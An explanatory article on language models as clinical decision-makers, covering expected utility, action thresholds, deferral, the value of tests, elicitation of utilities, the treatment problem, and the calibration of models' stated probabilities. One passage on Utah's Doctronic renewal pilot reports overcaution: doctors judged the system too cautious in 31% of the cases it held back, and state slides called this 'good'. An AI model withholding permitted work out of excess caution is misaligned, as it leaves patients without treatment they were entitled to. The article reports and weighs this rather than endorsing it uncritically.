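# Language models as decision-makers in healthcare: beliefs, utilities and hidden trade-offs

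## What does it mean for a language model to make a clinical decision?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It builds a reply by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model to predict the continuation of enormous amounts of writing, then adjust it towards replies that human raters prefer. Hospitals have used predictive software for years, but each program did one job, such as detecting sepsis. A language model responds to almost any medical question in ordinary prose, and its replies often recommend a course of action.

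Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to examine such replies. It splits a choice into two parts: how likely each possibility is, and how good or bad each action would be if that possibility were true. A bad recommendation can come from either part, and the remedy depends on which part is at fault.

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to a health chatbot at midnight. His chest has felt tight for an hour, he is not sure it is serious, and he wants to know what to do. The chatbot tells him to see a doctor within two days. This advice is a choice among several possible replies, even though it sounds like medical information. The chatbot could have told him to call an ambulance, go to the emergency department, or take an antacid and wait, or it could have asked whether the pain spreads to his arm. Any of these replies could be the best one or a poor one, depending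 on what is causing the tightness, which is still unknown.

In decision theory that unknown fact is the *state*: here, whether he is having a heart attack. The *evidence* is what the model has to go on, which is his message and nothing else. The *action* is the advice. An *agent* is whatever takes in evidence and selects an action, and the word implies nothing about awareness. (In the software industry "agent" usually means something narrower, a system in which a model carries out a series of steps with other programs as its tools.)

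If someone asks the model how likely a heart attack is and it replies "10%", that figure is its *stated probability*. This differs from the probabilities the model computes for the next word, and it may also differ from whatever drove the model's advice. A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an action is in a given state. Keeping the man at home is fine if he has strained a muscle but very bad if he is having a heart attack, which would be a *missed case*. Sending him to hospital with a strained muscle is a *false alarm*, which takes up a night of his time and some staff time. The worse a missed case is compared with a false alarm, the lower the probability of a heart attack at which sending him in becomes the better action.

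So a probability of 10% does not settle what to tell him. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different actions, because they weigh missed emergencies and false alarms differently. Stroke and sepsis protocols are designed to tolerate many false alarms. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent may each reasonably want a different balance between the two errors. If a model's operator hasn't specified a balance, the model still has to reply, and its replies taken together will favor avoiding one error over the other to some degree.

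Two further terms describe the quality of the probabilities. *Discrimination* is how well they rank ill patients above healthy ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the patients given a 10% probability of disease, about one in ten should have it. A model that gave a 2% probability of heart attack to every patient who was having one and 1% to everyone else would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, and its probabilities would be useless to anyone who took them at face value.

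### Four roles, and who acts last

How much the model's choice of reply matters depends on how the reply is used. If the man asks only what can cause a tight chest, the model is answering a question. It still chooses whether to list heart attack first and whether to add a warning, but he draws the conclusion himself. If he asks what to do, the model is advising a patient. A consumer service can move from the first role to the second within one conversation. The best-documented example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, released in early 2026, because researchers have tested its advice on whether to seek emergency care. In both roles, the reply reaches the patient without going through a clinician.

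A model can also recommend to a clinician, who then decides, as in the first phase of a Utah programme for renewing prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), dated 6 January 2026, announced it as the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system may legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. Drug Topics (2026) describes the technology as generative AI, and KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* calls it a chatbot. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about medical history, and then either proposes a renewal or passes the case on. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews each refill the system recommends before it reaches a pharmacist, according to the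 Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Early figures show how a decision differs from a prediction, even in so narrow a task. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that the system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the remaining cases it held back, for instance to ask for a laboratory test, and the doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of them. Out of every 100 requests, then, doctors did not endorse about six or seven proposed renewals and found the system too cautious in about nine cases. Slides from the State of Utah describe the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". This judgement about utilities holds if an unnecessary delay does less harm than an unsafe renewal. That seems likely for most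 of these drugs, though delay can harm a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting. The numbers of cases are small, and a reviewer's agreement does not establish that the patient had a good outcome.

The fourth role is acting without case-by-case approval, which Utah's rules allow in the second phase of the refill pilots. In that phase, the system may send a renewal straight to the pharmacist, who can still refer it to a physician. For Doctronic, a group of drugs can enter the second phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the state's approval. An update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after launch, placed the pilot in the first phase, and Origo reported in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every proposal.

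A second company, Nolla Health, started on 5 October 2026 with software that examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. The state allows the move to weekly review only if the software and physicians agree at least 95% of the time. Neither HealthDay nor the state says that Nolla's software is a language model. In Utah, at least, the fourth role is so far allowed under conditions but is not an established practice.

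Utah also requires every clinical pilot to stop and hand over a case that exceeds its limits. This handover, called *deferral*, is itself an action and takes time and staff. The agreements are meant to ensure that a company gains nothing by deferring less often. In general, the state becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. None of the pilots has included emergency care, so the man with the tight chest could not be a patient in any of them, though he can still type the same message into a consumer assistant.

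### Whether a model has beliefs and preferences

It is natural to say that the model "believed" a heart attack was unlikely, or "preferred" to avoid a false alarm. These words have two possible interpretations, which require different evidence.

On the first reading, the words summarise behaviour. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proved that if an agent's preferences among options are consistent enough, one can describe it as if it had probabilities and utilities and chose the action with the best average result. This does not imply anything about what goes on inside the agent. A handful of choices is also not enough to separate the probabilities from the utilities. If a model sends nobody to hospital, its behaviour fits a belief that heart attacks are very rare and equally fits a view that false alarms are terrible.

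Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, separate the two by asking for the probability in one conversation and for the decision in another. They then check whether any roughly rational decision-maker who held the stated probability could have made those decisions. "Roughly" leaves room for some randomness in the choices. The check has two parts:

- The stated probability should contain everything the model has picked up about the illness that bears on the decision. Take all the patients for whom the model stated 10%. If those it sent to hospital turn out to be ill more often than those it sent home, some information reached the advice without reaching the number.
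- The choices should follow the number. As the stated probability rises, the advice should shift towards actions that are worth more when the disease is present.

Neither part assumes anything about how the model weighs the two errors. The framework does, however, require that utility depend only on the action and the state, not on the evidence. Without this restriction, one could explain any pattern of advice without referring to the model's beliefs about the patient's heart. For example, one could suppose that the model assigns higher utility to sending people to hospital when their message contains the word "tight".

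On simplified diagnostic tasks, the probabilities that models stated did not fully match those implied by their decisions, though the gap was small for the strongest models. That seems close enough to make "as if" descriptions of those models useful on similar tasks. But passing both parts of the test shows only that a model's behavior can't be distinguished from that of an agent that acts on the belief it reports.

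The second reading requires a matching state inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar on either one and seeing which bet they take. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether money would matter to it if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is also unclear whether language models have preferences from which beliefs could be inferred. But researchers can inspect every number in the network if the developer grants access. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking there for an internal marker of truth or confidence, and they set four criteria for calling it belief-like, each of which can be met to some degree.

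The first criterion is accuracy, which means the marker should mostly be right on settled questions where the model ought to do well. The second is coherence, which means the marker should be consistent with logic and probability, so that high confidence in "this is a heart attack" goes with low confidence in "this is not a heart attack". It should also stay the same when a statement is rephrased. The third is uniformity, which means the same way of reading the marker should work across subjects, including hearts, rashes and the locations of cities. The last is use, which means the marker should actually guide what the model writes.

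These are hard to meet. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a method that used a model's internal activity to classify statements about common facts as true or false, with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

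Some critics hold that looking for beliefs in a language model is misguided, because the model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply shows that a language model could have belief-like states but, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, not that any current model does. One of their premises, that the behaviour of language models is quite limited, has weakened since they wrote in 2024. Models now order tests and treat simulated patients over many steps, which gives an observer far more behaviour to study, although the point about payment still holds.

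The "as if" reading lets a hospital predict how a model will treat similar cases, compare two models, and ask whether a run of missed cases came from poor probabilities or from a poor weighting of errors. It does not show that the stated probability caused the advice, or that the model will behave the same way on cases or prompts unlike those tested. A verified internal state would support a claim about causes, and might reveal that a model's stated probability differs from the one it uses internally. However, outsiders rarely have the access to commercial models needed to verify such a state, and the four criteria for it cover only beliefs. Claims about preferences use the "as if" reading, so saying that a model weighs a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm means that its choices look that way.

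### Why examination scores do not settle the matter

Language models have done well on medical examinations for some years. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT answered 65.8% of 509 neurology questions correctly at the first attempt, and models have improved since. These scores are evidence of medical knowledge, and a model could hardly make good decisions without it. But an examination normally counts how many answers match a key, so every wrong answer loses the same single mark.

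If a test question asks for the most likely cause of this man's symptoms, the keyed answer may well be acid reflux. A model that put the chance of a heart attack at 10% and one that put it at 0.1% would both be marked correct. But the advice he needs depends on that chance and on how bad it would be to miss a heart attack.

Models that estimate probabilities well can still make very different decisions. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, the models all ranked written cases by urgency very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the clear emergencies, while the other models in the comparison caught between 94% and 100% but also sent 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies to hospital.

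Examination questions also supply evidence that a clinician would have to gather, and each test takes time and money while the patient may be getting worse. Meincke and colleagues give the example of bleeding inside the skull after an injury, where waiting 30 minutes for an ultrasound of the heart would be a mistake however informative the scan. To test a model under these conditions, they connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a commercial simulator used in medical training. The model had to question the virtual patient, order tests, treat, and decide when to stop. Across four acute cases, it matched or outperformed medical students, who had made more than 14,000 runs, on completion rate, speed and diagnostic accuracy. It talked to the patient less than the students did, and less than the emergency physician who served as the expert benchmark.

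This is better evidence about decisions than an examination score, and it favours the model, though it comes from only four scenarios with simulated patients. Meincke and colleagues report time, cost, accuracy and communication separately and choose not to weight them into a single grade. Whether a quicker diagnosis makes up for a shorter conversation depends on what the patient or the hospital cares about.

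## How does expected utility turn a probability into an action?

Utility is meant to provide a common unit for comparing benefits as different as a quicker diagnosis and a shorter conversation. Once every combination of action and state has a utility, an action's *expected utility* is found by multiplying its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the products. This is the average utility of taking that action in a great many cases with the same probabilities. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility or, if the numbers are losses, the one with the lowest expected loss.

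Suppose the man with the tight chest has a 10% chance of a heart attack. Assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a missed case, and 0 to a correct decision. Sending him to hospital is a mistake with probability 0.9, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Keeping him at home is a mistake with probability 0.1, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The chatbot should send him to hospital, because that has a slightly lower expected loss. If his chance of a heart attack were 8%, the expected loss would be 0.92 for sending him and 0.80 for keeping him at home, so he should stay at home.

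*Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) explains that decision analysts treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. On this view, one man can have a 10% chance of something that either is or isn't happening to him, and two people with different information can properly give different figures. Henrion et al. also stress that expected utility theory is *normative*. It prescribes choices to anyone who accepts certain conditions of consistency, and it doesn't claim to describe how people actually choose, which psychologists have found is often quite different. Many people who examine the conditions find them compelling, but some do not, so the standing of expected utility as a standard for medicine is in dispute.

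### The threshold

The sums for the man at 10% and at 8% came out on opposite sides, so there must be a probability in between at which the two actions are equally good. Write p for the probability of disease, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of a missed case (a false negative). Then:

- Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP.
- Holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN.

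Acting is better when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Rearranged, that is the condition

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the *threshold* for acting. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a ratio of 10:1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the ratio is 1:10, the threshold is 10/11, and one should act only when about 91% sure.

| Cost ratio (missed case : false alarm) | Act when the probability is above |
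|---|---|
| 1:10 | 90.9% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 2:1 | 33.3% |
| 5:1 | 16.7% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% |
| 20:1 | 4.8% |
| 100:1 | 1.0% |

The probability above which acting is the better choice depends only on the ratio of the false-alarm cost to the missed-case cost. A worked example in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets these costs at 20 and 80 and the probability at 0.30. The expected cost is then 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so acting is better. Costs of 1 and 4 would lead to the same decision. Knowing only one of the costs is not enough to set the threshold. With a missed-case cost of 80, the threshold is about 1% if the false-alarm cost is 1 and 80% if it is 320.

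At a given probability p, the two actions have equal expected utility when a missed heart attack is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a wasted night in hospital. For the man at 10%, that ratio is 9:1, so anyone who thinks a missed heart attack is more than nine times as bad should send him to hospital, whether they would say ten times or fifty. At 40%, any ratio above 1.5:1 leads to the same decision. Henrion and colleagues recommend this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis, because it shows whether changing an uncertain number would change the decision.

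Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the threshold to medicine in a slightly different form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who does or does not have the disease. The benefit B is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. Treating has the higher expected utility when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is H/(H + B).

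This is the same formula, with H as the loss from a false alarm and B as the loss from a missed case, but it shows more clearly what those losses are. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 a heart attack scores 50 at home and 70 in hospital, while a strained muscle scores 100 at home and 98 in hospital. Then B is 20, H is 2, and the threshold is again 1/11. The loss from a missed case is the 20 points that hospital care would have saved, however bad the heart attack itself is. If treatment did no good, B would be zero and the threshold 100%, so it would never be right to treat even a terrible disease.

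A hospital that sorts many patients with one tool can use the same reasoning to choose the tool's threshold. The tool's *trade-off curve*, which statisticians call the ROC curve, plots the share of true cases it catches against the share of healthy patients it flags at each threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both shares. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the curve at its best point as H/B divided by the odds of disease. If B is ten times H and one patient in ten is ill, the odds are 1 to 9 and the slope is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Lowering the threshold then raises expected utility as long as each extra percentage point of healthy patients flagged brings more than 0.9 extra percentage points of true cases caught. If only one patient in a hundred is ill, the slope is 9.9, and the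 best point is much further down the curve, where the tool flags fewer healthy patients and catches fewer true cases.

The threshold stays at 1/11 in both hospitals, because a calibrated probability already reflects how rare the disease is. The rule fails when probabilities are badly calibrated. The model that ranked patients perfectly but never gave anyone a probability above 2% would send nobody to hospital at this threshold.

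### Adding the option to defer

So far the chatbot has had two choices, but it could also pass the man to a nurse on a telephone line. Deferring to the nurse takes staff time and adds delay, and the nurse may make mistakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) include a penalty for deferral when they infer the trade-offs behind models' diagnostic choices. They treat this penalty as fixed, whether or not the patient is ill.

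If deferring costs 0.5 and the other costs stay at 1 and 10, holding back has an expected cost of 10p, which is more than 0.5 when p is above 0.05. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is more than 0.5 when p is below 0.5. Deferring is therefore the best choice when p is between 5% and 50%. For the man at 10%, the nurse is a better choice than the hospital because the expected cost is 0.5 rather than 0.9.

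Deferring can be the best choice only if it costs less than c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN). This limit is the expected cost of the better of the other two actions at the threshold, where that cost is highest. With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed case, the limit is 10/11, or about 0.91. The limit is always lower than the cost of a false alarm, so a handover that costs more than sending the man to hospital unnecessarily is never the best choice, however bad a missed case would be. When the deferral cost, c_D, is below the limit, deferral is best at probabilities between c_D/c_FN and 1 − c_D/c_FP.

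Assuming a fixed loss of utility from deferring is convenient but doubtful in an emergency, because waiting for a nurse does little harm to a man with a strained muscle and may do great harm to a man with a heart attack. Suppose instead that deferring loses 0.3 units of utility if the patient is well and 3 if he is ill. The lower end of the band hardly moves, from 5% to about 4%, but the upper end drops from 50% to about 19%. When the probability of illness is between 19% and 50%, a system that assumed a fixed loss would hand the patient over to a nurse when it should send him straight in.

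### What a test is worth

A test is another way to put off the decision, and we can use expected loss to work out how much it is worth. Suppose the man's chance of a heart attack is 8%, which is below the threshold of 1/11. Without further information he should stay at home, at an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 = 0.80. Now suppose a test comes out positive in 90% of people who are having a heart attack (its sensitivity) and negative in 80% of people who aren't (its specificity).

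Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to follow as a count of people. Of 1,000 men like him, 80 are having a heart attack and 920 are not. The test is positive in 72 of the 80, and wrongly positive in 184 of the 920. So 256 men test positive, and 72 of them, or 28%, are having a heart attack. Of the 744 who test negative, 8 are, which is about 1%. In symbols, the probability after a positive result is

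(0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.2) = 0.072/0.256 ≈ 0.28.

The two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so men who test positive should be sent in and the others should stay at home. Per 1,000 men, this policy produces 184 false alarms and 8 missed cases, so the expected loss per man is 0.184 × 1 + 0.008 × 10 = 0.264, compared with 0.80 without the test. The test is therefore worth doing only if its expense, discomfort and delay together amount to less than 0.536, or a little over half a false alarm. If the nurse from the previous example is also available at 0.5, a man should see her when there is no test, and also after a positive result, since his 28% probability then lies inside the band where deferral is best. The expected loss with the test is then 0.256 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 10 = 0.208, so the test is worth at most 0.5 − 0.208 = 0.292.

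A test that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the man's chance of a heart attack had been 50%, a negative result would have lowered it to 11%, still above the threshold, so he would have gone to hospital whatever the result.

Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a general procedure in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result. For the test described here, the thresholds are about 3% and 39% if testing lowers utility by 0.1.

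The questions a chatbot asks a patient are tests in this sense. Asking the man whether the pain spreads to his arm takes him a few seconds, so it is worth asking even if the answer would only occasionally change the advice. A long series of questions is harder to justify when each one delays the ambulance.

### How to measure utilities

The numbers 1 and 10 were made up. Health economists have developed methods for getting such numbers from people, usually on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

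In the *standard gamble*, an interviewer describes a condition, such as severe angina (chest pain on slight effort). The person chooses between living with angina for ten years for certain and accepting a treatment that gives ten healthy years with probability q and otherwise kills at once. The interviewer varies q until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at q = 0.90, the utility of living with angina is 0.90, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0, where 1 is the utility of the healthy years and 0 is the utility of immediate death.

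In the *time trade-off*, a person chooses between ten years with angina and fewer years in full health, with no gamble involved. If the person finds ten years with angina and eight healthy years equally good, the utility of living with angina is 8/10, or 0.80.

Multiplying such a utility by the years spent in the condition gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, in which one year of full health counts as 1. QALYs allow treatments that lengthen life to be compared with treatments that only improve it. The calculation assumes that every year in a given condition is worth the same, but people don't always feel that way.

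The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different utilities for the same person, and the standard gamble usually gives the higher one. Most people dislike risking death when they have a safe option, so they accept the gamble only at good odds, which raises the utility. In the time trade-off, people give up years at the end of life, and those who care less about distant years give them up more readily, which lowers the utility. It is hard to say which method is right, because the standard gamble follows directly from expected utility theory, but people tend to violate the theory in this sort of choice.

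The disagreement can change a treatment decision. Suppose a drug restores full health for ten years to patients who have a certain disease and would otherwise live with angina, but its side effects cause a loss of 0.2 QALYs in patients without the disease. Under the standard gamble, ten years with angina are worth 9 QALYs, so the drug's benefit is 1 QALY and the threshold for giving it is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Under the time trade-off, those years are worth 8 QALYs, so the benefit is 2 QALYs and the threshold is 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. A patient with a 12% chance of the disease should therefore get the drug under the time trade-off but not under the standard gamble.

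Recent experiments with language models mostly skip these interviews and set the relative weight of different errors directly, for instance by counting a missed emergency ten times as much as an unnecessary referral. This is simpler, but whoever sets the weight makes in one step all the judgements that the interviews would have drawn out separately. Henrion and colleagues describe the strategy of decision analysis as "divide and conquer", meaning that it replaces one hard judgement about what to do with several easier ones about probabilities and preferences. These judgements are still subjective, but other people can see and dispute them.

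### From paper to programs

Doctors and computer scientists have worked with these ideas for more than sixty years. Ledley and Lusted (1959) applied symbolic logic, probability and "value theory" to physicians' reasoning in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science*. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, rates it the most important article in the field before 1960. Most early research aimed only at reaching the correct diagnosis from everything in the medical record. Computers of the time ran jobs in batches, so a program could not request one finding, process it and then request the next.

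*Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) surveyed the clinical work and found that it dealt mainly with how an individual should choose, while health planners used related methods, especially cost-benefit analysis, for decisions about groups. A British film from about that period, transcribed by the Wellcome Library (2009), presents maximising expected utility as the doctor's objective and as a way to make the best use of a limited health budget.

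Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the approach early and then largely dropped it. According to Henrion and colleagues, many came to think that it required an impractical amount of computation and was too crude to express what experts know. The first complaint was partly justified, because a patient can have several diseases at once. A program that considers 20 diseases therefore faces more than a million possible combinations, each with its own probability.

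*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed the methods that revived interest in this approach. One was the belief network, a diagram showing which facts bear directly on which others, so that a program can leave out the links that don't matter. Influence diagrams add the available actions and their utilities. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) described Pathfinder, a program built on probability and decision theory that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Eric Horvitz also co-wrote the 2026 triage study that tested language models with stated cost ratios.

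The people who built such programs had to supply the probabilities, and also the utilities if the program was to recommend an action. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could therefore look for the probability or utility that led to it. Language models learn to write about treatment without anyone supplying either, which raises the question of what their training makes them good at.

### The treatment problem

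Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that language models are good at something other than choosing treatments. He defines the *treatment problem* as finding the rule that uses a patient's characteristics to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility for that patient. His running example is whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and thereby the risk of heart attack and stroke.

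When the chatbot decides whether to send the man to hospital, its advice has no effect on whether he is already having a heart attack, so the probability of a heart attack can be the same for every action. A statin, however, is supposed to change what happens, so choosing it requires the probability of each outcome *if the patient were given the drug*. Weisenthal writes this as P(u | do(t), x), where u is the resulting utility, t the treatment and x the patient's characteristics. The "do" marks an intervention and distinguishes this probability from what medical records contain, the frequency of the outcome among patients who happened to take the drug.

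A drug's observed association with an outcome can have the opposite sign from its causal effect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 high-risk patients and 200 of 1,000 low-risk patients take a statin. The drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter in both groups, from 20% to 15% in the first and from 4% to 3% in the second. In the pooled records, 126 of the 1,000 patients on statins have a heart attack, compared with 72 of the 1,000 who take none. The drug seems harmful because doctors gave it mostly to high-risk patients. Averaging over the two groups in proportion to their size correctly shows that 9% would have a heart attack if everyone took the drug and 12% if nobody did.

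That correction works only if the records contain the characteristic that distorts the comparison, here the patient's prior risk. Weisenthal notes that socioeconomic status might be missing, and that such an omission can't be detected from the data alone. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug by chance. The threshold formula also needs a causal estimate, because the benefit B is the *effect* of treating an ill patient.

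Doctors rarely do the whole calculation. US guidelines recommend a statin when a patient's calculated risk of heart attack or stroke passes a cut-off such as 10%. Weisenthal lists several ways this shortcut can miss the best choice. The risk calculator estimates the risk among people with similar characteristics and does not adjust for everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill. Statins may work better at some ages than at others. A single cut-off also leaves out side effects and how much a particular patient minds them.

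The importance of that last point can be worked out with a formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues. They argue that the classic threshold does not apply when the "disease" is the very event that treatment is meant to prevent, because the chance of the event then enters the sum twice, once as the probability of disease and once inside the utilities. Their main example is a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one. They propose to treat the underlying condition as certain and to set a threshold for the risk of the event instead:

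threshold = (relative badness of the treatment's harm) × (risk of that harm) / (proportion of events prevented).

Suppose, using invented rates, that a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and causes muscle pain in 5% of patients. If a patient thinks the muscle pain is half as bad as a heart attack, the threshold risk for taking the drug is 0.5 × 0.05/0.25 = 10%, the same as the guideline's cut-off. If the patient thinks it is a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 2%. A patient with a 5% risk of a heart attack should therefore refuse the drug in the first case and take it in the second, but the guideline would give the same advice in both. Djulbegovic and colleagues believe that neglected preferences and double counting may help explain why the classic model's thresholds have often looked implausible to doctors and why few of them use it.

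A model trained on medical notes would learn to write the plan a clinician would probably have written. Its training rewards matching the clinicians' choices, regardless of what later happened to the patients. Weisenthal imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitated them perfectly would do the same, whether or not the prescriptions reduced heart attacks.

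The later stage of a chatbot's training, on raters' preferences, maximises a utility, but that utility is the user's satisfaction with an answer. If the raters preferred diet and exercise to drugs, the chatbot would tend to recommend diet and exercise, although the raters' tastes don't affect the chance that either will prevent a heart attack. A chatbot's recommendation may also change with who asks, even though the best treatment for a patient with given characteristics and preferences does not. Weisenthal cites an experiment in which the recommendation depended on whether a clinician or an insurance agent asked the question.

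The argument is about what training aims at, so it can't establish that the resulting advice is bad. Imitating doctors who choose well produces good choices, and Weisenthal accepts that departing far from standard practice has its own dangers. He also concedes that a clinician who does a formal analysis with a wrong estimate of side effects may decide worse than one who does no analysis. A language model can also look up a guideline or trial results and reason from them. Weisenthal compares asking a language model for advice to asking a chatbot to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room. The guess may be good, perhaps better than a person's, but one could instead measure everyone and take the average.

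To train a system on the treatment problem itself, engineers would need to know how patients fared and how they felt about it. Weisenthal suggests extracting this from follow-up notes, which for statins might mean looking ten years ahead, and then rewarding the system for good outcomes while keeping it reasonably close to normal practice. But this kind of learning works best where mistakes do little harm. A chess program can play a million games against itself, and a company can try out different replies on its users, but nobody may hand out statins at random outside a strictly supervised trial. For now, he sees a more modest role for a chatbot, which would list a drug's risks and benefits. Someone would check the list, and the patient and clinician would use it to decide.

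## Do the probabilities a model states fit the facts and its own actions?

A language model will give a probability for almost any diagnosis or side effect if asked. Expected-utility calculations need these probabilities, so anyone checking such a calculation has to check them too. A stated probability may differ from how often the event really happens, or it may have little to do with the advice the same model gives. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a doctor can sincerely hold a mistaken belief and act on it consistently, and a model could give a sound 10% probability from a guideline but base its advice to the patient on something else.

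### Stated risks and what happened to the patients

*CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of clinical language models have focused on discrimination and paid little attention to calibration. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group patients with similar predicted probabilities, find each group's gap between the average prediction and the share of patients who had the outcome, and average the gaps over all patients. An error of 0.10 means predictions are off by about ten percentage points on average.

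Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found a very wide gap between how well a model ranked patients by risk and how well its probabilities matched actual death rates. They tested an open model small enough to run on a laptop, using records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database common in research. The model estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital from what had been recorded up to 24 hours after admission. It ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a standard machine-learning method trained on cases from the database. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died, and its calibration error was 0.286.

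The same model's confidence in its answers to medical examination questions had a calibration error of only about 0.03 to 0.06. Good calibration on examinations therefore doesn't carry over to patients. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to local rates. One patient's record doesn't show how many patients die in that particular hospital.

An error of this kind can change decisions as much as a change in values would. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model overstates every patient's odds by the same factor. Odds are p/(1 − p), so 31.2% corresponds to odds of 0.45 and 2.6% to odds of 0.027, and the factor is about 17. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm should act when the odds reach 1 to 10. If it applied that threshold to the model's raw numbers, it would act at true odds of about 1 to 170, as if it considered a missed case 170 times as bad as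 a false alarm.

Poor calibration can be corrected using data from a small number of patients if their outcomes are known. Lee and colleagues used between 50 and 200 such patients to fit a correction with two adjustable numbers, which reduced the calibration error for deaths to 0.007 without changing the ranking of patients. A hospital could do the same with its own records. This is harder for a company that runs a consumer chatbot, because the users don't come from one population and the company rarely learns what happened to them.

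Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to chatbots. Before testing the model, Lee and colleagues adapted it on clinical notes from the same family of records, which may have helped its ranking. They also took the probabilities from the network's scores for the possible answers instead of having it write a number. These scores can differ from stated probabilities, and *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* is subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites earlier question-answering experiments in which models' stated confidence did better than the scores inside the network.

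The same pattern appears in probabilities elicited from general-purpose models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers many prediction tasks, not all of them clinical, and reports that models often ranked cases well by risk but misjudged how large the risk was. On many tasks, the probabilities were still useful for deferral because they helped identify cases where the model was likely to be wrong. They helped most on tasks where the model already predicted well.

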